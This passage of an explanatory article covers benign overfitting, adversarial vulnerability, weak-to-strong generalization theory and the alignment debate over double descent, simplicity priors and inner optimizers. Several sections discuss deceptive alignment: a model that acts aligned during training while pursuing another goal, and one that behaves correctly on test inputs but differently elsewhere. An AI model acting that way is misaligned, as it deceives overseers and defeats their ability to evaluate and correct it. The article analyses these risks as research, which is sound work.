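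Suppose instead that there are 100 examples and five strong directions with variance 1, which carry all the signal. The squared length of the true coefficient vector and the noise variance are both 1. We then add weak directions that are unrelated to the labels, keeping their total variance at 10. The errors below come from a large-sample approximation that Mallinar and colleagues use.

| Weak directions | Variance of each | $n/R_{k^*}$ | Approximate excess error |
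|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Least squares on the five strong, informative features alone would have an excess error of 0.053. With 100,000 weak, useless features added, the model fits every noisy label exactly and does about as well. The weak features make the matrix $XX^\top$ approximately equal to the strong features' matrix plus 10 times the identity, which is what a ridge penalty of 10 would produce. The perfect fit therefore shrinks the coefficients in the strong directions by about a tenth, almost exactly as ridge regression would.

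If each of the 100,000 weak directions had a variance of 0.001 instead, the implied penalty would be 100. This would roughly halve the true coefficients and raise the excess error to about 0.27, nearly all of it from lost signal.

Bartlett and colleagues show that if the data has infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance with eigenvalues $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. They say their theorem doesn't directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components.

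Later work has extended the theory, but its results still depend on the data. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) covers solutions that minimize measures of size other than the sum of squares, and finds that whether they overfit benignly can depend on whether the data is Gaussian. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the results for neural networks require many more dimensions than data points.

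### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues ask what happens when the task stays the same and only the dataset grows, which they consider more realistic. They sort training procedures by the limit of their expected test error:

| Type | Limit in regression | Limit with $K$ equally common classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | best achievable error | best achievable error | ridge regression with kernels, networks stopped early |
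| Tempered | worse than the best, but finite | between the best and random guessing | copying the nearest neighbor's label, networks trained to a perfect fit |
| Catastrophic | infinite | random guessing, $1 - 1/K$ | regression at the double descent peak |

Mallinar and colleagues flipped various shares of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained large ResNets to classify its images as animals or vehicles until they fit the training labels perfectly. As the training set grew, the error on correctly labeled test images leveled off above zero, and at a higher value when more labels had been flipped. The same thing happened on a much easier problem, where every input had the same true label and a small network only had to learn a constant. Networks trained on images of house numbers came close to benign behavior when training was stopped at the best moment, but not when it continued until they fit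 every label.

They derived the boundaries between the types for kernel regression, which very wide networks approximate. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$ and there is no ridge penalty, test error approaches $\alpha s$, where $s$ is the best achievable error. For one common kernel on $d$-dimensional data, $\alpha$ is $(d+1)/d$, so the excess error is $s/d$. Tempered overfitting can therefore be nearly harmless when $d$ is large. If the eigenvalues fall much faster, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic.

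The networks that fit their noisy labels perfectly in these experiments had extra test error that more data didn't remove, so it's too strong to say that neural networks overfit benignly. However, the datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether other tasks would be different. These networks can still show double descent, since test error can fall after the peak without reaching the best achievable level.

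### Adversarial examples

A model that perfectly fits noisy labels can be easy to attack even when its average error is low. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to cause a mistake. A model's adversarial error is the probability that some small change to a random input will make it answer wrongly.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues point out in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that a classifier could be right everywhere except at the exact locations of its mislabeled training examples. Its test error would be zero, because a new input almost never lands on one of those points, but an attacker could move any nearby input onto one.

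Their theorem makes this general. Suppose a number $B$ of small balls of radius $\rho$ together contain a fraction $c_1$ of all inputs. Each ball holds at least $c_2/B$ of the probability and only one true class. If a share $\eta$ of the training labels is flipped at random and the number of training examples is at least

$$\frac{B}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{B}{\delta}$$

then with probability $1-\delta$ every ball contains a mislabeled example. Any classifier that fits the data perfectly then has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ for changes of size $2\rho$. With 100 equally likely balls covering everything, 1 percent of labels wrong and $\delta = 0.01$, about 92,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable.

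To test this, Sanyal and colleagues took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When there was enough pixel noise for the network to tell the images apart and memorize the wrong labels, test error stayed near zero for a range of flip rates while adversarial error jumped. With little pixel noise, the network couldn't memorize the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. In the network's internal representation, most successful attacks lay close to mislabeled training examples. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, before the network had fit the wrong labels.

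They also gave 15 percent of the MNIST training images random labels. A normally trained network fit them all. A network trained to resist attacks misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

The regression example with 100,000 weak directions has the same weakness. Fitting the noise gives the weak directions coefficients with a total squared length of about 9.5, compared with 1 for the true coefficients. This adds only about 0.001 to the error on a random input, because the weak features vary little. But if an attacker shifts the weak features by 0.5 in the direction of those coefficients, about a sixth of the features' typical length, the prediction moves by about 1.5. The squared length is roughly $ns$ divided by the total weak variance, and benign overfitting requires that variance to become small compared with $n$. The squared length, and with it the vulnerability,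 therefore grows without limit as the average error approaches its minimum. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a result of this kind, in which the adversarial risk grows without limit even though the true function is robust.

It is less certain how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, drop the assumption about single-class balls. However, they estimate that their theorem would need about $10^{784}$ training images to guarantee the effect that experiments on MNIST had shown with 50,000. They also prove that no theorem covering every classifier and every kind of data can do much better, so the rest of the vulnerability must come from the networks' inductive bias or from special properties of the data. In their experiments, human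 labeling mistakes did less harm than the same number of random ones.

How a model is trained can also affect its robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a 2023 proof by Chen and colleagues that linear classifiers trained on moderately perturbed inputs can overfit benignly and still be close to optimally robust.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

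The clearest technical use of benign overfitting in alignment is in the theory of weak-to-strong generalization. Developers steer language models partly by training them on human judgments. If models start doing things people can't reliably evaluate, some of those judgments will be wrong. Researchers hope that a capable model could fit the flawed labels and still do what the labelers intended.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human. They trained the small model, or teacher, on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see what it was capable of, and reported the share of the gap that the student had closed:

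$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{larger model with correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one image experiment, accuracy was 56.6 percent for the teacher, 64.2 percent for the student and 74.9 percent for the larger model trained on correct labels. The student therefore recovered 41.5 percent of the gap between the other two.

On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers align models.

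The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data. The student therefore can't have been memorizing individual examples, and was instead learning to predict the teacher's labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

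### Wu and Sahai's theorem

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) constructed a case in which a strong student model fits every label from its weak teacher, including the wrong ones, and still becomes almost perfectly accurate. Both models are linear classifiers on fixed Gaussian features, which represent what each model learned in pretraining. The correct label is the sign of a single feature, and training picks the minimum-norm classifier that fits the labels.

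The student has $n^p$ features, of which $n^r$ are "favored", meaning they have higher variance than the rest. The favored features account for a share $n^{-q}$ of the total variance. The teacher has a subset of these features, described by exponents $p'$, $r'$ and $q'$, and favors the useful ones less. The feature that determines the label is favored in both models. The teacher trains on $n$ correct labels and then labels $n^u$ new examples for the student, with $u > 1$.

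As $n$ grows, the teacher's accuracy falls toward 50 percent if $p' + 1 < 2(q' + r')$. The student's accuracy approaches 100 percent if

$$u > q' + r' - \min\{1-r,\; p+1-2(q+r)\}$$

and 50 percent if $u$ is below that value. The theorem also requires that $q'+r' > 1$ and that $u$ be less than both $q + r$ and $\tfrac12\,(p+1+q+r-q'-r')$, so there can't be too many weak labels either.

For example, let $p = 2$, $r = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$ for the student, and $p' = 1.7$, $r' = 0.5$ and $q' = 1$ for the teacher. If $n$ is 10,000, the student has 100 million features and the teacher about 6.3 million. Each has 100 favored features, whose variance is about 630 times that of the other features for the student but only about 6 times for the teacher. Under the theorem, the student succeeds when $u$ is between 1.1 and 1.3, or with about 25,000 to 158,000 weak labels. The theorem describes a limit, so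 these sizes only illustrate the scaling.

The teacher's labels depend slightly on the right feature and mostly on millions of irrelevant ones. Its errors are deterministic, since it always gives the same input the same label, and the student has all the features needed to reproduce them. But the errors depend on far too many features for the student to learn them from the available labels, so they act like noise in its training data. The right feature affects every label slightly, and it varies so much in the student's representation that a small coefficient on it has a large effect. The minimum-norm solution therefore relies on this feature and spreads its fit to the errors across many low-variance directions, as in Bartlett and colleagues' regression.

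Wu and Sahai write the student's score on a new example as $A x_* + B g$, where $x_*$ is the right feature and $g$ is independent noise. $A$ measures how much of the true signal has survived both rounds of training and $B$ how much contamination has joined it. The student's accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{A}{B}$$

This is 53 percent if $A/B$ is 0.1, 75 percent if it is 1 and 97 percent if it is 10. More weak labels raise $A/B$ in the successful case.

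The student's advantage comes entirely from its better features. If teacher and student have the same features, a failing model can't improve itself with any number of weak labels. With better features, a student trained on many weak labels can succeed in some cases where it would have failed if trained on the teacher's original $n$ correct labels.

Wu and Sahai suggest that the theorem might describe fine-tuning that hardly changes a model's weights, since the model is then approximately linear in features from pretraining. This does not settle whether real fine-tuning, which often makes several passes over a small dataset, changes the weights little enough for the theorem to apply. They also argue that the jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy depends on the label lining up exactly with a favored feature. Otherwise, they would expect accuracy to rise from one intermediate level to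 another, which is closer to what Burns and colleagues observed.

### Later theories of weak supervision

Much of the later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions about features. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general condition for benign overfitting on weak labels. Roughly, the student does well, however closely it fits those labels, if the teacher's representation can express nearly all of what the student could learn about the task. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data grows even if the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds that in some settings the student beats the teacher only if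 a particular part of the target function is small compared with the teacher's error.

These models are still linear in their trained parameters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student that learns its own features. Each input contains an easy clue to its label, a hard clue, or both. The teacher is linear and can use only the easy clue, so it guesses on inputs that contain only the hard one. It still correctly labels inputs that contain both, and the student can learn from these what the hard clue means.

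In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, where the teacher was 85.1 percent accurate, a student trained on 75 weak labels fit them perfectly and did no better than the teacher. With 2,000 labels, it again fit them perfectly but beat the teacher, which is benign overfitting. With 20,000, it became almost perfectly accurate early in training, while it still disagreed with the teacher's wrong labels, and then got worse as it fit them. Oh and colleagues proved the early success but only observed the later decline. They attribute the decline to the wrongly labeled examples, which produce most of the remaining training error once the student has learned the clues, so further training mostly makes the student unlearn what was right.

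A similar rise and fall appeared on modified MNIST images. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its teacher with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's results varied by one to four points from run to run, so this is weak evidence for the pattern.

The decline with plentiful data also fits Wu and Sahai's expectation that a student will imitate its teacher once weak labels greatly outnumber features. Benign overfitting on weak labels therefore seems to need an intermediate number of them, enough for the student to learn the signal but too few for it to learn the teacher's systematic errors.

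### Systematic and strategic errors

All these results depend on the teacher's mistakes being hard for the student to learn. In the regression example with five strong directions, random label noise with a variance of 1 led to an excess error of about 0.05. Suppose we replace that noise with an error of the same variance that equals a strong feature unrelated to the true answer. The minimum-norm solution then reproduces about 91 percent of the error, and the excess error rises to about 0.83. More data would make this worse, because the model would learn the mistake more accurately.

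Burns and colleagues ran an experiment close to Wu and Sahai's setting. They trained students on all of a language model's internal features for science questions, and each teacher on only the first several. The students hardly improved on their teachers and reproduced many of their errors. When the teachers' labels were replaced with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, the students did much better than their labels. The first result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiment used about 13,000 weak labels, which was probably more than the number of features. But it shows that a student with more features than its teacher can still end up imitating it.

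They then compared other kinds of mistakes made at the same rate, such as mislabeling the longest questions or those that a strong model answered correctly with the most confidence. The results varied greatly, and students learned to mislabel the longest questions especially fast. How often a supervisor is wrong is therefore a poor predictor of what a student will learn.

Wu and Sahai expect the same in an extension of their model, though they did not prove it. If the teacher relies on a wrong feature that has intermediate variance for the student, enough weak labels should teach the student to imitate the teacher. Human errors may well be of this kind. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so human mistakes could be among the easiest things for them to learn.

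Other theories imply the same limit. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it approximates the teacher's average prediction. Averaging removes variance but not bias, so it doesn't correct a mistake that every version of the teacher would make. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels doesn't lead to the right function even with unlimited data. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the weak model's errors help set a lower bound on the student's error. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly summarizes the theory as showing that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these.

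A change in the data can also remove part of the benefit. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers data in which an irrelevant feature tends to accompany the right answer in some groups of examples. Part of the student's guaranteed gain requires those groups to be equally common in the teacher's and the student's training data.

The theorem applies even less to strategic errors. A teacher trying to mislead the student could choose mistakes that are easy to learn, or make them only where they matter most. Wu and Sahai's teacher errs because it has poor features and too little data. Their student has no goals, and they test it on inputs from the same distribution as its training data. A deceptively aligned student that answered correctly on such inputs and behaved differently elsewhere would have the same near-zero test error.

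## How double descent entered alignment writing

Hubinger used double descent in lectures before he wrote about it. In December 2019 he said he had included it in his talk on "Risks from Learned Optimization" ever since he read Belkin and colleagues' paper. He used it to answer a question the talk was bound to raise: if inner optimizers are simple, compressed policies, why worry about them as networks get larger and have less need to compress?

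On December 5, 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues announced "Deep Double Descent" in a blog post. Within a day, Hubinger published *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where a lot of alignment research first appears. A few days later, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Hubinger why he thought the result was so important. Hubinger realized he hadn't fully explained this and posted a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, on December 18.

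### Hubinger's first post

Most of "Understanding 'Deep Double Descent'" summarizes the experiments. Hubinger starts his explanation of them with a passage in which Belkin and colleagues describe inductive bias as a form of Occam's razor. Near the interpolation threshold, very few parameter settings fit the training data, perhaps only one that training could realistically reach, so inductive bias has almost no effect on which one training finds. A much larger network can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and SGD finds one that its inductive bias favors. Since the larger network also predicts better, Hubinger concluded that SGD happens to have the right inductive bias. He explained the effect of label noise in the same way. At the threshold, the network has to fit the noise however it can, while a larger network can fit it in the simplest way.

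Hubinger discussed safety mostly in one paragraph of the post. He called the result "strong evidence for the critical importance of implicit simplicity and speed priors", where a speed prior is a preference for functions that take little computation. He wrote that such priors create strong incentives for inner optimizers, which are compressed policies, and for pseudo-alignment, because the priors favor simple, fast stand-ins for the intended goal.

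He was more tentative about deceptive alignment, which he said these priors "could also" encourage, and he relied on two older arguments for this. One is about the universal prior, which gives every possible program a weight that depends on its length. Some of the short programs that predict the data well might contain agents with goals of their own. The other concerns whether the smallest circuit that can perform a task might contain such an agent.

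The reference to speed is hard to justify. None of the double descent experiments measured how much computation the learned functions need, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" had given speed as a reason to expect models to store answers instead of searching for them. Hubinger's follow-up discusses only simplicity. He also described double descent as "a highly universal phenomenon in modern deep learning", although Nakkiran and colleagues had found no peak for ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 without added label noise.

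Hubinger wrote that little was known about the inductive biases themselves, and called their nature the most important open question. He discussed two candidates. One is that SGD tends to settle in broad, flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely increase the loss. The other is the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains small subnetworks that happen to start close to a good solution. In what he labeled speculation, he suggested that a network past the threshold can rely on these subnetworks, while a network at the threshold needs all its capacity to fit the data. He ended the post by calling for more research on inductive biases, because they affect how likely inner optimizers and pseudo-alignment are. The post contains no prediction about how dangerous large networks will be.

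### The argument as numbered premises

Hubinger doesn't number his steps, but the two posts together make this argument:

1. Past the interpolation threshold, larger models with zero training error generalize better than smaller ones.
2. The improvement comes from inductive bias.
3. That inductive bias is approximately a preference for simplicity.
4. So larger models with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones.
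5. Inner optimizers are simple, compressed policies.
6. So making models larger doesn't remove the pressure toward inner optimizers, and may add to it.
7. A strong preference for simplicity may also favor deceptive alignment.

The reasoning behind premise 2 is that every model past the threshold already fits its training data perfectly, so a better fit can't explain why the larger ones predict better. Hubinger noted that double descent happens even without explicit regularization, so he attributed the improvement to the architecture and SGD.

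Premise 3 has the least support in the posts. Hubinger introduces it with "if you buy that". In a footnote he adds that we should expect it if Occam's razor is the right prior, because if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, that one must be simpler. This nearly defines the simpler model as the one that generalizes better. Under that definition, premise 4 would follow almost automatically from premise 1, but it would no longer be clear that inner optimizers are simple in the same sense.

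Hubinger hedged premise 4 in several ways. It obviously fails if simplicity means having few parameters. He didn't think it held for Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object) either, because trained weights contain a lot of noise. He suspected that larger models would be simpler counting only their "essential complexity", but he gave no way of measuring this. He also limited the claim to models with zero training error, and wrote that before reaching that point, larger models can certainly be more complex than smaller ones.

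Premise 5 carries no such hedge, although "Risks from Learned Optimization" had been less sure how strongly realistic training would select for inner optimizers.

Premise 6 was aimed at the belief that inductive biases stop mattering as datasets and models grow, which Hubinger called a myth. He had heard people infer this from Bayesian statistics, where the influence of the prior fades as data accumulates. He thought inductive biases would be unimportant only right at the interpolation threshold, where there is hardly any choice of solutions. Past the threshold, they determine which perfect fit training finds, and a model that trains for only a few steps hasn't yet learned enough from its data to override them.

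### A Bayesian version of double descent

*Inductive biases stick around* also contains a sketch of how double descent might arise from Bayesian reasoning alone. Imagine a procedure that considers a growing set of hypotheses. At each stage it picks the hypothesis $h$ with the highest posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. This is the same as picking the hypothesis with the lowest cost in bits:

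$$\text{cost}(h) = -\log_2 P(h) - \log_2 P(\text{data} \mid h)$$

The first term is small for simple hypotheses if the prior favors simplicity. The second is small for hypotheses that fit the data well. Some invented numbers show how this could produce a peak:

| Hypotheses considered | Cheapest one available | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the labels it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
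| Few | a rough version of the true pattern | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| More | a convoluted rule that fits every label | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Very many | the true pattern plus a list of noisy labels | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The procedure moves from the rough pattern to the convoluted rule because the rule fits better, and this may raise its test error. When the last hypothesis becomes available, the fit can't improve further, so the whole gain comes from simplicity. Hubinger called the two stages a "likelihood descent" and a "prior descent", and thought this was a good model of modern machine learning.

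Shah objected in the comments that the procedure takes the prior into account from the beginning. If the convoluted rule had taken 55 bits instead of 45, the procedure would have kept the rough pattern, and there would have been no peak. He also pointed out that this kind of double descent depends on the best hypothesis being unavailable at first. Hubinger agreed that this was exactly his model. In reply to the first objection, he suggested that real training may weight the prior too little relative to fitting the data.

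Another commenter asked whether double descent would still appear if one averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of picking one. The later finding that Bayesian averaging over many solutions removed double descent suggests that it wouldn't. If so, the peak comes partly from committing to a single solution, which an ideal Bayesian wouldn't do.

### Objections to the follow-up

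Hubinger originally ended the follow-up by saying that larger models generalize better because they are simpler, not because they are more complex. Matthew Barnett found this implausible and asked whether a person's concept of a dog should then be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger reworded the ending to give simplicity as a reason for better generalization in addition to a closer fit to the data. He explained that double descent only supports comparing models trained on the same dataset. A brain has learned from far more data than a classifier, so its concept of a dog is probably more complicated even if brains are very good at finding simple models.

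A commenter called samsamoa pointed out that the peak appears only when a model is trained for far longer than necessary, and that early stopping removes it. Hubinger accepted this, but replied that his broader point was that bigger models have better inductive biases as well as being able to fit larger datasets. However, giving up the peak weakens the evidence for premise 2. Networks stopped early haven't fit their training data perfectly, so a larger one may do better because it fits better, because it has a better inductive bias, or both. Samsamoa thought that fit and inductive bias both improve smoothly as models grow.

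Shah thought Hubinger's case for premise 6 conflated growth in the dataset with growth in the model. Inductive bias matters less when the dataset grows and the model stays the same size, but it matters more when only the model grows, because the model can then fit the same data in more ways. In practice developers usually increase both, so increasing size is not enough on its own to support premise 6.

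John Maxwell questioned the word "simple", which in machine learning usually means either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description. A function can gain one property without the other. Penalizing large weights makes it smoother, for example, and rounding the weights to fewer digits shortens its description. The argument for inner optimizers concerns functions with short descriptions, but SGD might favor smooth ones.

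Maxwell argued that even if smooth functions and optimizers both tend to be compressible, it doesn't follow that SGD finds optimizers. Cats and dogs are both mammals, but seeing a cat doesn't make it likely that you are looking at a dog. This is a serious problem for the argument as Hubinger stated it, because Belkin and colleagues had measured the size of the weights as a sign of smoothness, not description length. Maxwell expected that advanced AI would eventually need to favor short descriptions to stay competitive, but wasn't convinced that SGD already does.

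### Shah's newsletters

Shah also discussed the posts in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest that he edited. In issue 77, published the same day as Hubinger's follow-up, he admitted that he had wrongly dismissed double descent. When he first read Belkin and colleagues' paper, he had thought their curves came from changes of method at the threshold. The random-feature models could have small weights only once there were many perfect fits, and the tree models changed from single trees to averages of several. Curth and colleagues developed this objection almost four years later.

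Shah had a similar complaint about the neural networks: he thought that reusing a smaller network's weights exaggerated the peak. At the threshold, the networks that reused weights had a test accuracy of about 80 percent, compared with about 85 percent for those trained from scratch. The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues still convinced him that double descent was real, though he doubted that it would appear in networks as people normally use them.

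Shah still didn't accept the usual explanation, that some inductive bias picks out good solutions, because such a bias should operate throughout training and help at the threshold too. He suggested that the bias might work only when the parameters can move in some directions without raising the training error. At the threshold, the training examples leave hardly any such directions, while a larger network has many. This is close to what happens in linear regression, but Shah didn't see how it could explain a second descent during the training of a single network.

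In issue 78, Shah explained why he wasn't persuaded by the safety argument either. He thought the empirical results showed that double descent happens in some situations, but not that it happens in most realistic ones. Hubinger had taken double descent as real and concluded that larger models are simpler. Shah found it more natural to start from the belief that larger models are more complex and conclude that something strange was going on with double descent.

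Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, because there is so much data to train on. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, couldn't fit its training data. If this remained true, premise 1 wouldn't apply to the systems people were worried about. But Shah didn't think the case for inner optimizers should depend on that premise. Humans can't memorize everything they see and hear, but he thought they should still count as inner optimizers.

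A reader replied that a model only needs to be able to fit the data with enough optimization to count as overparameterized, and that a person has about 30,000 synapses for every second of life. Shah conceded the point was fair but said that the relevant training process for humans was evolution, which had used vastly more data than one lifetime provides. Another reply, apparently from Hubinger, agreed that advanced AI would be "quite underparameterized" but maintained that double descent still showed that larger models can do better by being simpler. If advanced AI is underparameterized, this argument relies on extending a finding about models with zero training error to models that never reach it. Whether current systems reach zero training error is a separate empirical question.

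### The variance explanation

About a year later, issue 129 covered Yang and colleagues' *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), which measured bias and variance separately as networks widened. Bias fell steadily, as in the textbook account, but variance rose and then fell. Total error, the sum of the two, therefore keeps falling if bias is much larger than variance throughout, but falls, rises and falls again if bias is large at first and variance overtakes it. Label noise increases variance, which would explain why researchers often had to add noise to see a peak.

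Shah liked this explanation, although it left open why variance should rise and then fall. His guess was that networks of intermediate size differ most from one training run to the next because they have the most choice in which patterns to learn. If a dataset contains ten small patterns that each improve predictions slightly, a network that can learn only one of them has ten ways to do so, a network that can learn five has 252, and a network that can learn all ten has only one. Shah described this guess as too high-level to be a real mechanism.

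Yang and colleagues found that most of the extra error on inputs unlike the training data came from bias, and that deeper networks had less bias. Nicholas, who summarized the paper for the newsletter, thought this suggested that larger models would become more robust, which would make powerful AI systems safer. Within about a year, then, alignment writers had used double descent and the research explaining it to support both worry and reassurance. But Nicholas's inference is about accuracy, and an inner optimizer with the wrong goal could also become more competent in unfamiliar situations as it grew.

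Shah later guessed that the arguments in Hubinger's two posts wouldn't hold up if someone rewrote them in terms of the variance explanation, though he hadn't thought about it much. He also said that his opinion of each underlying claim had hardly depended on whether he believed in double descent.

His doubt is reasonable, because falling variance means only that separate training runs produce increasingly similar predictions. The function they converge on could be simple or complicated. But the variance explanation doesn't refute Hubinger either, because larger networks would also have low variance if they reliably found the simplest function that fits the data. Measuring variance therefore can't settle premises 3 and 4, which require a direct test of simplicity.

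### The LessWrong review

LessWrong holds an annual review in which readers nominate, discuss and vote on older posts. Readers nominated "Understanding 'Deep Double Descent'" in the review of 2019 posts, and their comments show what people took from the post. The results of that review appeared in February 2021.

One reader praised Hubinger's post for explaining what might be one of the most striking discoveries in machine learning in 20 years. Another, a non-expert, said it had given them a basic grasp of some important theory and had "shaped my AI timelines to a noticeable degree," but didn't say whether they now expected advanced AI earlier or later. The post doesn't discuss timelines, but a reader might well expect faster progress after learning that enlarging a model can keep improving it past the point where textbook theory predicted worse performance. A third reader used the post as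 a mental hook for other ideas and found its implications tricky to interpret.

Other readers took up the safety argument. One focused on the idea that bigger models can be simpler, explaining that a model with too few parameters has to use each one for several purposes, which is messy, while a model with plenty of parameters can do the natural thing. Another considered double descent strong evidence that SGD has something like a simplicity prior, which might generalize badly by encouraging deceptive alignment. That reader used the result as a premise and dropped some of Hubinger's caution about what the inductive bias is.

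### Later citations

By February 2026, at least 52 other posts and comments had linked to *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, *Inductive biases stick around* or both. Half of them date from 2021 and 2022, and only ten from 2024 or later. Several are about particular theories of inductive bias, such as the lottery ticket hypothesis or speed priors. Double descent never became much of a topic in its own right on LessWrong. The site's *Double Descent* page is a stub that lists five posts: one by Hubinger, two issues of Shah's newsletter and two posts about memorization.

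Some of these links are only background reading. In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (November 2020), Mark Xu links to Hubinger's follow-up but never mentions double descent. Xu argues that many different goals would give a model a reason to act aligned during training, while few goals match the intended one. He adds that training corrects a goal less and less as it nears the intended one, for example when the two already agree in 99 percent of cases. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how its own training works, and may start to deceive before its goal is right. None of these steps depends on how test error changes with model size.

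Where Xu does discuss simplicity, he comes close to contradicting premise 7. If a model understands its training, it already contains a description of the intended goal, so the shortest way to give it a goal may be a pointer to that description. The model would then be aligned, and people could correct it. A deceptive model would need to store a separate goal, which would probably be fairly complicated by the time the model understood enough to deceive. Xu concludes that a simplicity bias slightly favors the correctable model, but notes that a very strong penalty on description length might still produce a deceptive model with an extremely simple goal.

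Hubinger placed less weight on double descent in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk transcript he posted in August 2022. By then he considered deceptive alignment the default outcome of machine learning and the source of most existential risk from AI. He argued for this under two assumptions about inductive bias, one that the result depends heavily on the path training takes, and the other that training nearly always ends up at the simplest model that fits the data, whatever the path.

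Hubinger cited two pieces of evidence for the second picture. One was grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data. The other was work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD reaches a particular solution about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the weights that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly toward the second picture, but said that both were real possibilities and that machine learning's inductive biases were still "really confusing". Premise 3 had become one of two scenarios, supported by newer evidence, and he meant his conclusion about deception to hold in both.

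Double descent appears as a premise in a fictional dialogue from September 2024 between a skeptic and an advocate of the view that deceptive alignment is a serious risk. The advocate cites it, along with the work of Mingard and colleagues, as evidence that SGD favors simple functions, and argues that deception is a simple strategy. The advocate puts the probability of deceptive alignment at 40 percent, but gets nearly all of it from other scenarios, such as training models to pursue long-term goals or models imitating other AI systems. The argument from inductive bias is a fallback, meant to show that the probability would exceed 1 percent even if all those scenarios failed.

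The advocate also changes the claim slightly, saying that larger models have a stronger simplicity bias. Hubinger's original explanation didn't require this. In his account, a larger model can fit the training data perfectly in more ways, so a bias of the same strength can find a simpler fit. The difference matters for premise 6. A stronger bias would favor simplicity more in everything the model learns, including its goals, while a larger set of candidates leads to a simpler result only if it includes one that the smaller model couldn't represent or reach in training.

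## Are larger networks simpler?

Hubinger's argument requires larger networks to be simpler than smaller ones when both fit the same training data perfectly. Double descent experiments measure only test error. The footnote about Occam's razor in *Inductive biases stick around* infers simplicity from test error, which is circular. Testing the claim requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't use test error. Researchers have proposed several such measures, but these often give conflicting results.

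### What "simple" could mean

| Meaning | A trained model is simple if |
|---|---|
| Small norm | the sum of its squared parameters is small |
| Smoothness | small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output |
| Description length | a short program or code specifies the function it computes |
| Effective dimensionality | the training data pins down only a few directions in its parameter space |
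| Compressed file size | an actual compression method can store it in few bits |
| Share of parameter space | randomly chosen parameters often compute the same function |

A single training example shows that these meanings differ. Suppose a linear model is trained on one example with two features, $(1, 1)$, and label 1. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit it perfectly. The minimum-norm solution is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a sum of squares of 0.5. The sparsest solution, which has the fewest nonzero coefficients, is $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, with a sum of squares of 1. The sparse solution is shorter to write down if one lists only the nonzero coefficients, but the minimum-norm solution is smoother, since its output changes by at most 0.71 when the input moves by one unit, compared with 1 for the sparse solution. For a new input $(2, 0)$, the minimum-norm solution predicts 1, while the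 sparse solution $(1, 0)$ predicts 2.

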